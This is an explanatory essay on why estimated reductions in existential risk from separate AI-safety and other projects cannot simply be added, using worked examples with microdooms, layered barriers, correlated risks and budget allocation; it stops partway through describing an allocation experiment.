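# Why existential risk reductions from separate safety projects do not add up, and what that means for crediting single grants

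## What it means to say that a grant reduces existential risk

Charitable foundations and private donors fund research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a disaster humanity could not recover from. To choose among proposals, some funders estimate how much each project would lower the probability of such a disaster. They then rank the estimates, divide them by cost, or add them up to judge a portfolio. Each of these steps requires a definition of the disaster, a starting probability and a unit. Adding the estimates also requires an assumption about how the projects affect one another, which an evaluator can easily make without noticing.

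### The catastrophe and the baseline

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and also any permanent, drastic loss of what that life could have become. As Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, some outcomes that leave humans alive could be about as bad as extinction, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ended or a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuilt an advanced civilisation. Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event roughly that bad or worse. Other writers count only extinction because it is easier to model, which is part of the reason Thorstad (2023) does so in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. One evaluator might then credit a project that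 works only against permanent dictatorship with a large reduction in existential risk, and another might credit it with none, even if they agree about the project itself.

The baseline is the probability of catastrophe that an evaluator expects without the project, taking into account what others will do. Thorstad cites two estimates of existential risk from all sources, not AI alone: 16.6% from the philosopher Toby Ord and a median of 19% from the attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Ord's figure already allows for a serious response to the dangers, and he would put the risk about twice as high under business as usual. If a project removes a tenth of the baseline risk, it removes 3.3 percentage points from a baseline of 33%, but only half as much from one of 16.6%. An evaluator who uses the higher figure therefore credits the project with reducing risk that Ord expects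 other people to remove anyway.

### Absolute reductions, relative reductions and microdooms

A "20% reduction in risk" is ambiguous. Thorstad points out that it can describe a fall from 10% to 8% or a fall from 30% to 10%. The relative reduction is the fall as a share of the risk that was there, and the absolute reduction is the fall in percentage points:

absolute reduction = baseline × relative reduction

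A project that takes the risk from 20% to 18% reduces it by two percentage points in absolute terms and by one tenth in relative terms. If other people had already brought the risk down to 10%, the same relative reduction would be one percentage point.

Most single grants would change the probability of existential catastrophe by much less than a percentage point, so some writers count in microdooms. A microdoom is an absolute reduction of one in a million, so one percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. Some funders use the basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms.

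A microdoom can be priced in more than one way. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of one microdoom saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, roughly what the best global health charities need to save one, that reduction is worth $40 million. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, argues that a figure of this kind helps a donor choose between global health and existential risk, but is the wrong one for choosing among existential-risk grants. For that choice, the donor should ask how cheaply the available money can buy a reduction. NunoSempere supposes that all funders together spend everything they have and thereby bring existential risk to zero. The price is then about $5.4 million per basis point, or $54,000 per microdoom, which is some 700 times less than $40 million. This calculation gives every basis point the same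 price, which already assumes that reductions add.

### From a research grant to a number

Nobody can run the world many times with and without a grant, so randomised trials of its effect on existential risk are impossible. As a partial substitute, NunoSempere describes tracing the path from the project to its effect, estimating the chance of success at each step and the size of the effect at the end. For a research grant, the research must produce an output, somebody must use it, and that use must lower the risk.

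reduction = chance of an output × chance that someone uses it, given the output × effect on risk if used

Suppose an evaluator gives a team a 50% chance of producing a working method and gives developers a 10% chance of adopting it. If adoption would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, or 1,000 microdooms, the grant's expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50 microdooms. The evaluator should then account for the chance that another group would have supplied the same method in time. If that chance is 40%, the expected reduction due to the grant falls to 30 microdooms.

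The middle factor is often the hardest to judge, because it concerns people the grant does not pay. NunoSempere gives the example of ALLFED, a group that researches how to feed people after a global disaster. Its effect depends on others hearing its advice in the crisis and acting on it. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens treats the benefit of both technical and policy research as depending on what governments do. A project can also backfire. Rethink Priorities (2023) built a software model that compares projects across global health, animal welfare and existential risk. In one set of inputs for an existential-risk project, which users can change, the project has a 97.3% chance of making no difference and, if it does make a difference, a 30% chance of making things worse.

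The last factor, the effect of a method "if used", depends on which other safeguards are in place when somebody uses it. An evaluator who writes down 1,000 microdooms has already made assumptions about those safeguards, carefully or not.

NunoSempere finds it easier to guess how much the AI safety community as a whole has reduced existential risk, then divide the community's total cost by that reduction. Assuming a total reduction of 0.01% to 2%, a community of 300 to 10,000 people, and ranges for salaries and years worked gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a range that spans a factor of about 700. Even a narrow range would be an average across everyone's work so far, but a funder wants to know how much one more project would reduce the risk.

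### Three models of one added career

Both kinds of figure appear in Nikola's *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post that estimates the effect of one person's career. Nikola calls the post's models "extremely naive and simple" and assumes that existential risk from AI exceeds 20%. The models are useful here because they have few enough inputs to check by hand.

In Nikola's first model, the risk reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce. Nikola puts the current workforce at 350 people and the ideal one at 100,000, and supposes that going from nobody to the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. The second model assumes that the present 350 people together lower the risk by 10 points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The median person then averts 31 microdooms and the person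 at the 90th percentile 269, which is still below the mean of 286. The third model assumes that the risk falls linearly by 10 points as the workforce grows from 350 people to 10,000, so each added career averts 10 microdooms. Nikola concludes that one additional professional averts at least one microdoom under every model.

The spread between 10, 49 and 286 partly reflects different guesses about the world. It also reflects different questions. The 286 is an equal share of a total (10 points divided by 350), while the 49 is the effect of one person more. A short calculation shows how far apart the two can lie within a single model. The curve

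reduction from n people = 20 points × ln(1 + n) / ln(100,001)

reproduces Nikola's 49 microdooms for the 351st person. On this curve the first 350 people together achieve about 10.2 points, or 291 microdooms each on average. Yet if any one of them left, the loss would be only about 50 microdooms, and 350 losses of that size sum to 1.7 points. The evaluator who adds up what each person contributes given all the others misses five sixths of what the group achieves.

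The result also depends on the assumed size of the AI safety workforce. One commenter on the post thought 350 was too low, given growing public attention and support from well-known scientists. If the workforce is 3,500, the logarithmic curve gives about 5 microdooms per added career instead of 49.

Nikola defended the microdoom as a unit because people who disagree about how many future lives are at stake can still use it to compare projects by their effect on the probability of catastrophe. A commenter replied that a microdoom measures a change in total risk, whereas a project usually changes risk over some period. Two people may agree about a project's effect over that period and still differ a hundredfold in their microdoom estimates if they disagree about how long the dangerous time will last.

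In Thorstad's formula, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup> if each century carries the same risk r. Suppose a project lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19%. If every later century is safe, total risk falls by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. If four more centuries follow at 20% each, the chance of surviving all five rises only from 32.8% to 33.2%, a gain of about 4,100 microdooms, because humanity could survive this century and still be destroyed in a later one. Thorstad argues that people today can do something about risk in nearby centuries but much less about risk in distant ones, so it is important to state the period. The rest of the argument treats all the risk as falling within one period, which makes the two measures equal.

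### Joint effects and interaction

Adding per-grant estimates calls for some notation. For a set S of projects, write v(S) for their joint effect: the probability of catastrophe with none of them in place, minus the probability with all of them in place. The projects are additive if their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each would have alone. For two projects A and B, the interaction is the difference:

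interaction = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B})

A negative interaction makes A and B substitutes, each worth less when the other exists, and a positive one makes them complements, each worth more.

Adding stand-alone estimates to get a joint effect assumes that the interactions between projects are zero or cancel out. That assumption may be harmless for a few small projects, but the estimates cannot show whether it holds, because each one covers a single project. An evaluator could know v({A}) and v({B}) exactly and still not know what A and B achieve together.

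### Four projects

In an example with invented numbers, the baseline existential risk is 20% and a funder is considering four projects.

T is an interpretability tool, used to investigate how the internals of a trained AI system produce its behaviour. T alone lowers the risk to 18%, because some developers would use it voluntarily. R is a rule that requires developers to inspect a system before release. R alone lowers the risk to 19%, because inspections find little without a good tool. Together they lower the risk to 10%, because developers must inspect their systems and have a good tool for doing so.

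C is containment, which limits what deployed systems can reach and do. It halves whatever risk remains. D is an incident-response team that acts when a system starts to cause harm. It cuts whatever risk remains by a fifth.

| Projects in place | Remaining risk | Joint effect (percentage points) | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| T | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| R | 19% | 1 | 1 |
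| C | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| D | 16% | 4 | 4 |
| T and R | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| C and D | 8% | 12 | 14 |
| T, R, C and D | 4% | 16 | 17 |

For T and R, the separate effects sum to 3 points but the joint effect is 10, an interaction of +7. For C and D, the sum is 14 and the joint effect is 12, an interaction of −2. A funder who backed all four and added the separate estimates would report 170,000 microdooms, when the true figure is 160,000. The error is small only because the large gain from combining T with R happens to offset the overlap among the rest, so it is not evidence that adding works. If the funder had backed only T and R, adding would have given less than a third of their joint effect.

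Like the sums, each project's individual figure depends on which other projects are in place. T removes 2 points if nothing else exists and 9 if R is already law. C removes 10 points at the baseline and 5 after T and R, although it halves the remaining risk in both cases. It is therefore unclear which single number the funder should enter for each project.

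## Several barriers against one risk

Containment (C) and the incident-response team (D) are both barriers. Each can stop a threat by itself, so a catastrophe requires both to fail. Engineers call the use of several barriers defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests it for general-purpose AI and draws an analogy to infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but can reduce infections substantially in combination. An evaluator has to multiply the barriers' probabilities of failure to find their combined effect. Adding their separate effects usually gives too high a figure.

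### The product rule

Suppose a threat arises in 1,000 cases. It gets past the first barrier in 400 of them, and in 100 of those 400 it also gets past the second. The chance of passing the first barrier is 0.4, the chance of passing the second after passing the first is 0.25, and the chance of passing both is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Each further barrier contributes one more factor:

P(catastrophe) = P(threat arises) × P(it passes barrier 1) × P(it passes barrier 2, given that it passed barrier 1) × …

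The 0.25 is a conditional probability, because it describes only the threats that got past the first barrier. If the second barrier had faced all 1,000, it might have let through 150, since many of the threats the first one stopped would have been easy to stop. An evaluator who tested the second barrier by itself would then measure a failure rate of 0.15 and calculate 0.06 for the pair, when the correct rate is 0.1. The product rule is always exact with conditional probabilities, but with separately measured failure rates it is reliable only if the barriers fail independently.

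*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks of layered security for AI systems that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". By the product rule, a barrier that stops a given fraction of what reaches it removes the same fraction of the risk that would remain without it, as long as it doesn't change the other factors. Its worth in percentage points therefore depends on how good the other barriers are.

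### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the product rule to extinction, a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. They distinguish three barriers, which they call defence layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening at all. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. For a given risk, c is the probability that it gets past prevention, g the conditional probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the conditional probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction is

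p = c × g × e

Halving any one of the three factors halves p, but equal absolute changes do not have equal effects. Suppose c is 0.8 while g and e are both 0.5, so p is 20%. Lowering c by 0.1 reduces p to 17.5%, but lowering e by 0.1 reduces it to 16%, because 0.1 is a larger share of 0.5 than of 0.8. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing relative changes, by asking which factor we can halve the most times with the resources we have.

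A factor close to 1 is often a poor target by this test. The paper's example is a large asteroid. People could try to deflect it beforehand, which lowers c, or secure food production against its aftermath, which lowers e. But if it strikes and causes a catastrophe, that catastrophe will very probably be global, so g is close to 1. It is unclear what anyone could do to lower g, so the money should go to lowering c and e.

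Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending a substantial amount on each of the three barriers if the budget is large and each barrier has a decent chance of stopping the risk, because spending on any one barrier has diminishing returns. Suppose the first halving of c costs $10 million, the second $20 million and the third $40 million, while the first halving of e costs $30 million. A funder with $30 million should halve c twice and spend nothing on e. A funder with $60 million should also halve e, because that is cheaper than halving c a third time.

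The case for spreading money over substitutes rests on the rising cost of each further halving within one barrier. It does not require barriers to make each other more valuable, and in percentage points they make each other less valuable. If every halving of c cost $10 million, no matter how many came before, the funder in this example would never have a reason to spend money on e.

The model also makes it fairly easy to rank projects against the same threat. If C and D cost the same, C is the better purchase whichever other barriers exist, because it halves the remaining risk while D cuts it by a fifth. It is harder to judge whether either is worth its price, because that depends on how many percentage points of risk remain.

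Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between the layers. In a pandemic, restrictions on traffic might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment that would make it non-fatal. Such restrictions would lower g and raise e. If they halved g and raised e by a quarter, p would fall by 37.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at the response layer would overstate the benefit by a third. The evaluator could also understate the benefit, because the same restrictions might, as the paper points out, help against malicious attacks.

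### Containment and incident response together

A threat passes barrier C with probability 0.5 and barrier D with probability 0.8, so with both in place the 20% baseline risk falls to 20% × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8%. Together they reduce the risk by 12 percentage points, which is less than the 14 points we get by adding their separate reductions of 10 and 4.

The missing two points represent catastrophes that both projects would have prevented. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 would end in catastrophe at the baseline. C alone saves 100 of these, and D alone saves 40. D stops a fifth of the threats whether or not C would also have stopped them, so C also saves 20 of D's 40 futures. Adding 100 and 40 counts those 20 twice.

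The same reasoning works for any two barriers. If the baseline is r and the barriers have relative reductions a and b, then

joint effect = r × (a + b − ab)

interaction = −r × ab

For C and D the interaction is −20% × 0.5 × 0.2, or −2 points. It is negative for any two barriers that each remove a fixed share of the remaining risk, so such projects are always substitutes. Reliability engineers use the same expression in fault trees, which are diagrams of how parts can fail and together cause a whole system to fail. *Reliability Allocation, Fault Tree Method*, a NASA reference sheet by Adams, gives the probability that at least one of two events occurs as P<sub>A</sub> + P<sub>B</sub> − P<sub>A</sub>P<sub>B</sub>. Here the two events are "C works" and "D works".

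The order in which the projects arrive changes how much each one seems to achieve, but the total stays the same.

| Order of arrival | Fall in risk | Effect of C | Effect of D | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then D | 20% → 10% → 8% | 10 points | 2 points | 12 points |
| D, then C | 20% → 16% → 8% | 8 points | 4 points | 12 points |

D appears to be worth twice as much if it comes first, although the team does the same work equally well either way. If the funder of C and the funder of D each assume that the other project will not go ahead, they will report 10 and 4 points. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, but their combined claim exceeds the actual reduction by 20,000 microdooms.

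Public-health researchers meet this problem when they attribute deaths to causes. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives an invented example of five people who died after exposure to several risk factors. Removing either hepatitis C or smoking alone would have prevented 60% of the deaths. Removing both would have prevented only 80%, because some of the deaths needed both causes and either change would have prevented them. Researchers who estimate combined effects have to choose an order for the causes, for example by asking what share of deaths obesity causes after accounting for smoking.

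### Adding logarithms instead

The effects of barriers do add on a logarithmic scale, because relative reductions multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A convenient unit is the halving, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the risk before a project to the risk after it. C is worth 1 halving. D takes the risk from 20% to 16%, so it is worth log<sub>2</sub>(20/16), or about 0.32 halvings, whether it comes before or after C. Together they are worth 1.32 halvings, which reduces the 20% risk to 20%/2<sup>1.32</sup>, or 8%.

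Water engineers do this routinely, with factors of ten instead of two. NHMRC's *A3.12 Understanding log₁₀ reductions* explains that a "1 log" reduction in germs removes 90% of them, 2 log removes 99% and 3 log removes 99.9%. For recycled water, NSW DPIE's *Calculating Log Reduction Values* (2015) adds up the log reductions from each step of a treatment plant. Against viruses, primary treatment counts for up to 0.1 log, secondary treatment for 0.5 to 2 and chlorination for 1 to 4, for a total of 1.5 to 6.1. No single treatment barrier can count for more than 4, however well it performs. The cap prevents a plant from meeting its whole target with one excellent barrier, so it still has some protection if that barrier fails.

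Counting in halvings makes projects easy to combine but doesn't measure their value. Halving a 20% risk averts 100,000 microdooms, while halving a 2% risk averts 10,000, so a funder who paid the same for both would pay ten times as much per microdoom for the second. The safe procedure is to add the halvings for everything that will be in place, then convert the total back into percentage points.

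### When adding is accurate enough

Most grants are far smaller than C or D, and for two small grants the overlap hardly matters. Suppose the baseline risk is 20% and each grant cuts the remaining risk by 0.1%. Each alone would avert 200 microdooms. The overlap is 20% × 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.2 microdooms, so the two together would avert 399.8 microdooms instead of 400. Estimates of a grant's effect are too imprecise to detect that difference.

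If 1,000 such grants each remove 0.1% of whatever risk the others have left, the share remaining is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. The risk falls by 63%, from 20% to about 7.4%, rather than by the 100% that adding the relative reductions would give. The first grant averts 200 microdooms, and the last averts about 74.

| Number of grants | Sum of separate effects (microdooms) | Actual joint effect (microdooms) | Effect of the last grant (microdooms) |
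|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,991 | 198 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 19,042 | 181 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 78,724 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 126,461 | 74 |
| 2,000 | 400,000 | 172,960 | 27 |

Each overlap is small, but together they matter because 1,000 grants make 499,500 pairs. At a fifth of a microdoom each, the pairs account for 99,900 microdooms of double counting. Subtracting the full 99,900 takes away too much, because some futures would have been saved by three or more grants. Correcting for those futures adds back about 26,000 microdooms.

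With 2,000 grants, the sum comes to 400,000 microdooms, twice the original risk. Reliability software can produce a similarly impossible total. PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a manual page for a fault-tree program, describes a shortcut that adds the probabilities of the different combinations of failures that would bring a system down. The shortcut is acceptable when the probabilities are small, but with larger ones the total can exceed 1.

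A rough check is to add up the relative reductions of all the projects. If the sum is 10%, it overstates the joint effect by about 5%. At 50% the overstatement is about 27%, and at 100% it is 58%. The error depends on this sum, so an evaluator cannot justify adding by pointing out that each grant is small.

A funder who supports only ten of the 1,000 grants can still add up their effects if the baseline is right. With the other 990 in place, the risk is about 7.4%, so each of the ten grants averts about 74 microdooms, and their sum is within half a percent of their joint effect. If the funder starts from 20% instead, the sum is 2,000 microdooms, but the true figure is about 740. Nearly all of that error comes from ignoring the other 990 grants rather than from adding up the ten.

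If each grant costs $1 million, the first averts risk at $5,000 per microdoom and the last, which averts less, at about $13,600. A single price for every microdoom, like NunoSempere's, would in this case average prices that differ almost threefold.

### What the multiplication takes for granted

These calculations depend on three assumptions, any of which can be false: the evaluator has used conditional probabilities, each project removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, and all the projects address the same threat.

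Chemical engineers have long worked with the first assumption. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often something goes wrong in a plant and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says that this arithmetic gives the risk of a single cause-and-consequence pair to within an order of magnitude, and only if the safeguards are independent. Otherwise the engineers must use an event tree or a fault tree, which can represent how one failure affects another. Independence could matter a lot for AI safety too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) imagines ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

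Even for a single barrier, the probability of failure has to include everything that could stop it working. Bridges and colleagues describe pressure-relief valves that fail between 0.1% and 2% of the time. A relief valve is also useless if a nearby shut-off valve is closed, and at the same sites somebody had left that valve closed between 1% and 4% of the time. The committee writing the industry's guidelines therefore told plants with such shut-off valves to assume a 10% failure rate until they could show a lower one. An estimate of how often containment software fails could be too low for the same reason if it included flaws in the code but left out the chance that an engineer had switched the software off.

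The second assumption, that a project removes the same share of the risk whatever else is in place, let D count as "a fifth" in both orders. It could plausibly be wrong. C might stop the clumsy threats but not the capable ones, so that D could stop only a tenth of what got past C. The risk would then fall from 20% to 10% to 9%, a joint effect of 11 points. Or containment might slow an incident and give the response team more time. If D then stopped two fifths of what got past C, the risk would fall to 6% and the joint effect would be 14 points, exactly the sum of the separate effects. If D stopped more than that, the two projects would be complements.

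The interpretability tool and the inspection rule break this assumption much more severely. T alone cuts the risk by a tenth and R alone by a twentieth, so the product rule would predict 20% × 0.9 × 0.95 = 17.1% for the pair, but the risk falls to 10%. T and R are components of a single barrier, so multiplying their separate effects leaves out most of their combined effect.

The assumption of a shared threat can fail because there are many attempts instead of one. If each of n defences fails with probability p, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability p<sup>n</sup>. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds:

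L = 1 − (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose each barrier fails 10% of the time and attackers make 10,000 independent attempts. With three barriers, at least one attack is almost certain to succeed. A fourth lowers the probability to 63%, and a fifth to 10%. The fourth barrier removes 37 percentage points and the fifth removes 54, so the fifth is worth more because the fourth exists. Barriers are therefore substitutes against a threat that has one chance to get through, but they can make each other more valuable against repeated attempts.

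Barriers may also apply to different routes to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that blocking an essential step on one route reduces the risk from that route, but that an analyst must examine the alternatives before claiming anything about the total risk. If only half of the 20% baseline risk involves the systems that C contains, halving that part lowers the total to 15%, not 10%.

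NSW DPIE also tells water engineers to credit a scheme with the lowest total for any group. Cooking a crop earns 4 log of credit for the people who eat it, but does not protect neighbours exposed to spray from the field. Spray control and a buffer zone give the neighbours 1 log each. The engineers must therefore credit the scheme with the neighbours' 2 log, and cannot add the credit for cooking.

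Barriers that block entirely separate routes to catastrophe may have no overlap to subtract. Suppose C prevented only accidents and D only deliberate misuse, and C alone still lowered the risk by 10 points and D alone by 4. Together they would lower it by the full 14, provided that no possible future contained both an accident and an act of misuse that would each have been catastrophic.

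## Several separate risks to survive

If some futures contain both a catastrophic accident and a catastrophic act of misuse, a project that prevents accidents cannot save those futures by itself, because the misuse still destroys them. Together with a project that prevents misuse, it therefore achieves more than the sum of what each achieves alone. Two barriers against a single threat achieve less than that sum, because either barrier could have saved some of the same futures.

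### Two catastrophes in one period

To survive a period, in the sense of avoiding every existential catastrophe, humanity has to survive each separate risk. If the risks are independent, the probability of survival is a product:

P(survival) = s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × s<sub>3</sub> × …

Here s<sub>1</sub> is the probability of surviving the first risk, and so on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving AI and a 90% chance of surviving pandemics, so its overall chance is 72%. An AI project that raises the 80% to 90% brings the overall chance to 81%, a gain of 9 points. A pandemic project that raises the 90% to 95% brings it to 76%, a gain of 4 points. Both projects together bring it to 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, a gain of 13.5 points. This is half a point more than the two separate gains combined.

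The extra half point comes from futures that need both projects. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain an AI catastrophe and 100 a pandemic catastrophe, including 20 that contain both. Alone, the AI project prevents 100 AI catastrophes, but 10 of those futures still end in a pandemic, so it saves 90. The pandemic project alone prevents 50 catastrophes and saves 40 futures, because the other 10 still end in an AI catastrophe. Together, the projects also save five futures that neither could have saved alone.

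If two projects raise the survival probabilities of two independent risks by x and y, then

joint effect = x × s<sub>2</sub> + y × s<sub>1</sub> + x × y

interaction = x × y

The interaction is positive, so the projects are complements, but it is tiny for most grants. If one grant lowers AI risk by 1,000 microdooms and another lowers pandemic risk by 1,000, their interaction is one microdoom.

The factors s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>1</sub> matter more, because they don't shrink as the grant gets smaller. The AI project lowers AI risk by 10 points but total risk by only 9, and the pandemic project lowers pandemic risk by 5 points but total risk by only 4. A funder who adds 10 and 5 gets 15, which is too high even though the projects are complements. Adding 9 and 4 gives 13, which is slightly too low. An evaluator has to check whether figures measure changes in one risk or in the total before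 adding them.

The same correction applies to the original four projects. If their 20% baseline were the risk from AI alone and pandemics carried a separate 10% risk, every effect in the table would shrink by a tenth. Containment would lower total risk by 9 points instead of 10, as would the tool and the rule together.

### Risks that tend to coincide

The risks may not be independent. Toby Ord discusses how risks combine in chapter 6 and Appendix D of *The Precipice*. *A Critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a red-teaming exercise, finds several faults in chapter 6 but calls its mathematics of combined risks "very solid" and says it brings out some counterintuitive results. According to the critics' notes, *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord recommends calculating the answer for independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated risks to see how much it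 changes.

We can apply this check to the AI and pandemic projects, each of which prevents half of the catastrophes it targets. Here, full anti-correlation means that no future contains both catastrophes, and full correlation means that a pandemic catastrophe happens only in futures that also contain an AI catastrophe.

| Relation between the risks | Total risk at the start | AI project alone | Pandemic project alone | Both | Interaction |
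|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same future | 30% | 10 points | 5 points | 15 points | 0 |
| Independent | 28% | 9 points | 4 points | 13.5 points | +0.5 |
| Pandemic only where AI also strikes | 20% | 5 points | 0 points | 7.5 points | +2.5 |

In the last row, the pandemic project achieves nothing alone, because AI would still destroy every future the project saves from a pandemic. Once the AI project exists, the pandemic project adds 2.5 points. An evaluator who assumed independence would overstate what each project achieves and underestimate how much it depends on the other.

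Full correlation is an extreme case, but according to the notes Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. One plausible reason is that a single event can make several catastrophes more likely. A war between great powers, for example, could lead states to deploy AI carelessly and to develop biological weapons. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other. That is more than a percentage point, which he thinks makes such a war a larger contributor than most of the specific risks he examines.

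### Background risk

Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of reducing one existential risk often ignore the background risk from all the others, and so come out too high. His main example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its starting level. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, humanity would continue for a million years with ten billion people. Under one of their three models for the size of the biological risk, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

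Thorstad keeps the programme and the population but adds a risk of r per century from all sources. The number of further centuries that humanity can expect to survive is then about

(1 − r) / r

This is 99 centuries when r is 1% and four when r is 20%. If the programme lowers biological risk in every century, the cost per life-year stays at $18 to $50 when r is 1%, but rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 when r is 20%. The cost rises 400-fold because the 20-fold increase in r multiplies it by 20 twice. Each prevented catastrophe saves a future that is 20 times shorter, and humanity is less likely to reach the later centuries in which the programme would help. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, which Thorstad thinks is more realistic, the cost at 20% is $35,000 to $100,000. He compares these figures with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities.

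This discount is far larger than the one in the AI and pandemic example, where a 20% AI risk reduced the pandemic project's value by a fifth. Thorstad's model has no discount within a single century, because he assumes for simplicity that biological and other catastrophes never occur in the same century. The whole discount comes from later centuries, each of which carries the same risk.

Over many centuries, projects against different risks can also be much stronger complements. Suppose r is 20% and each of two projects would permanently cut it by 5 percentage points. Either project alone raises the expected number of further centuries from 4 to about 5.7. Both together raise it to 9, a gain of 5, while their separate gains add up to only about 3.3.

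These results depend on the risk staying high. Some writers expect it to fall soon to a permanently low level. Thorstad calls this view the Time of Perils Hypothesis and mostly sets it aside in the paper. If the hypothesis is right, a project that gets humanity through this century secures a very long future, and the main background risk left to subtract is that of this century.

The discount can also differ greatly between risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the existential risk from misaligned AI several orders of magnitude above the background extinction risk that AI might help to reduce. According to the paper, natural risks alone would leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years, and nuclear and biological weapons might shorten it by one or two orders of magnitude. Even if they shorten it to 3,000 years, the background risk is only about 3%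 per century. An AI safety project would then keep about 97% of its value over the next century, while a project against asteroids would lose a share of its value equal to the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.

*A Critique of The Precipice* supposes a one-in-six extinction risk from AI and a 1-in-100,000 risk from asteroids, and uses the ratio of these probabilities to estimate that eliminating the AI risk would be roughly 17,000 times as valuable. If the risks are independent, the corrected ratio is about 20,000, because AI would destroy a sixth of the futures that the asteroid project saved. This calculation assumes that AI doesn't affect the other risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that AI might raise or lower them, and that it isn't clear in advance which.

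### Dividing a budget among risks

Ord's rule is to divide the world's resources among existential risks in proportion to their contributions to total risk, when the risks are equally tractable or we have no idea which is more tractable. *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord does not justify the rule, and that the article it seems to come from only states it as a conjecture. It is also unclear what counts as a risk's contribution. In the AI and pandemic example, eliminating the AI risk would gain 18 points and eliminating the pandemic risk would gain 8. These gains sum to 26 points, but the total risk is 28%, because 2% of futures contain both catastrophes and eliminating only one risk would not save them.

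In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) solved a simpler problem exactly and then gave it to experimental participants. A decision maker has a fixed budget T to divide among independent risks. Spending v<sub>i</sub> on risk i raises the probability of surviving it from s<sub>i</sub> to s<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, where a<sub>i</sub> is the risk's addressability, the amount of survival probability each unit of money buys. The decision maker tries to maximise the product of the survival probabilities.

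The best allocation depends only on the budget and on the ratio s<sub>i</sub>/a<sub>i</sub> for each risk, which Elga and colleagues call complacency. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on it raises its ratio, and once that equals the next-lowest, the two risks should share whatever is left, and so on. If k risks receive money, each gets

v<sub>i</sub> = T/k + (average ratio of the k risks − s<sub>i</sub>/a<sub>i</sub>)

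The ratio is lower when addressability is high and, less intuitively, when the chance of survival is low. Elga and colleagues give an example with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). The 5-point gain is better than the 40-point gain because it multiplies the chance of survival by 2.25 instead of 2.

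Suppose each of those improvements would take the whole budget. The ratios are then 0.8 and 1.0, in units of the budget, so the formula gives 60% of the money to the first risk and 40% to the second. Humanity's chance of survival becomes 7% × 56%, or 3.92%, which is better than spending everything on either risk. In the earlier example, if the AI project and the pandemic project would each take the whole budget, the ratios are 8 and 18, which are so far apart that all the money should go to AI. Splitting is best only when the budget is large enough to close the gap between the ratios, and few single funders have that much money relative to the risks. Ord likewise thinks that individuals and small groups will probably do best by focusing on one risk.

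Elga and colleagues tested whether people divide money in this way. They recruited American adults online and asked each to act as the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the chance that any disaster would occur. The researchers generated 120 tasks with random survival probabilities and addressabilities, and each participant worked on six. The analysis covers the 2,072 people who passed a check that they were following the task.

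The researchers described the projects in three ways. They told 783 participants how much the money would reduce the probability of each disaster, and another 797 how much it would increase the probability of avoiding each one. The remaining 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that probability. This factor contains the same information as the ratio s<sub>i</sub>/a<sub>i</sub>, since the risk with the lowest ratio always has the highest factor.

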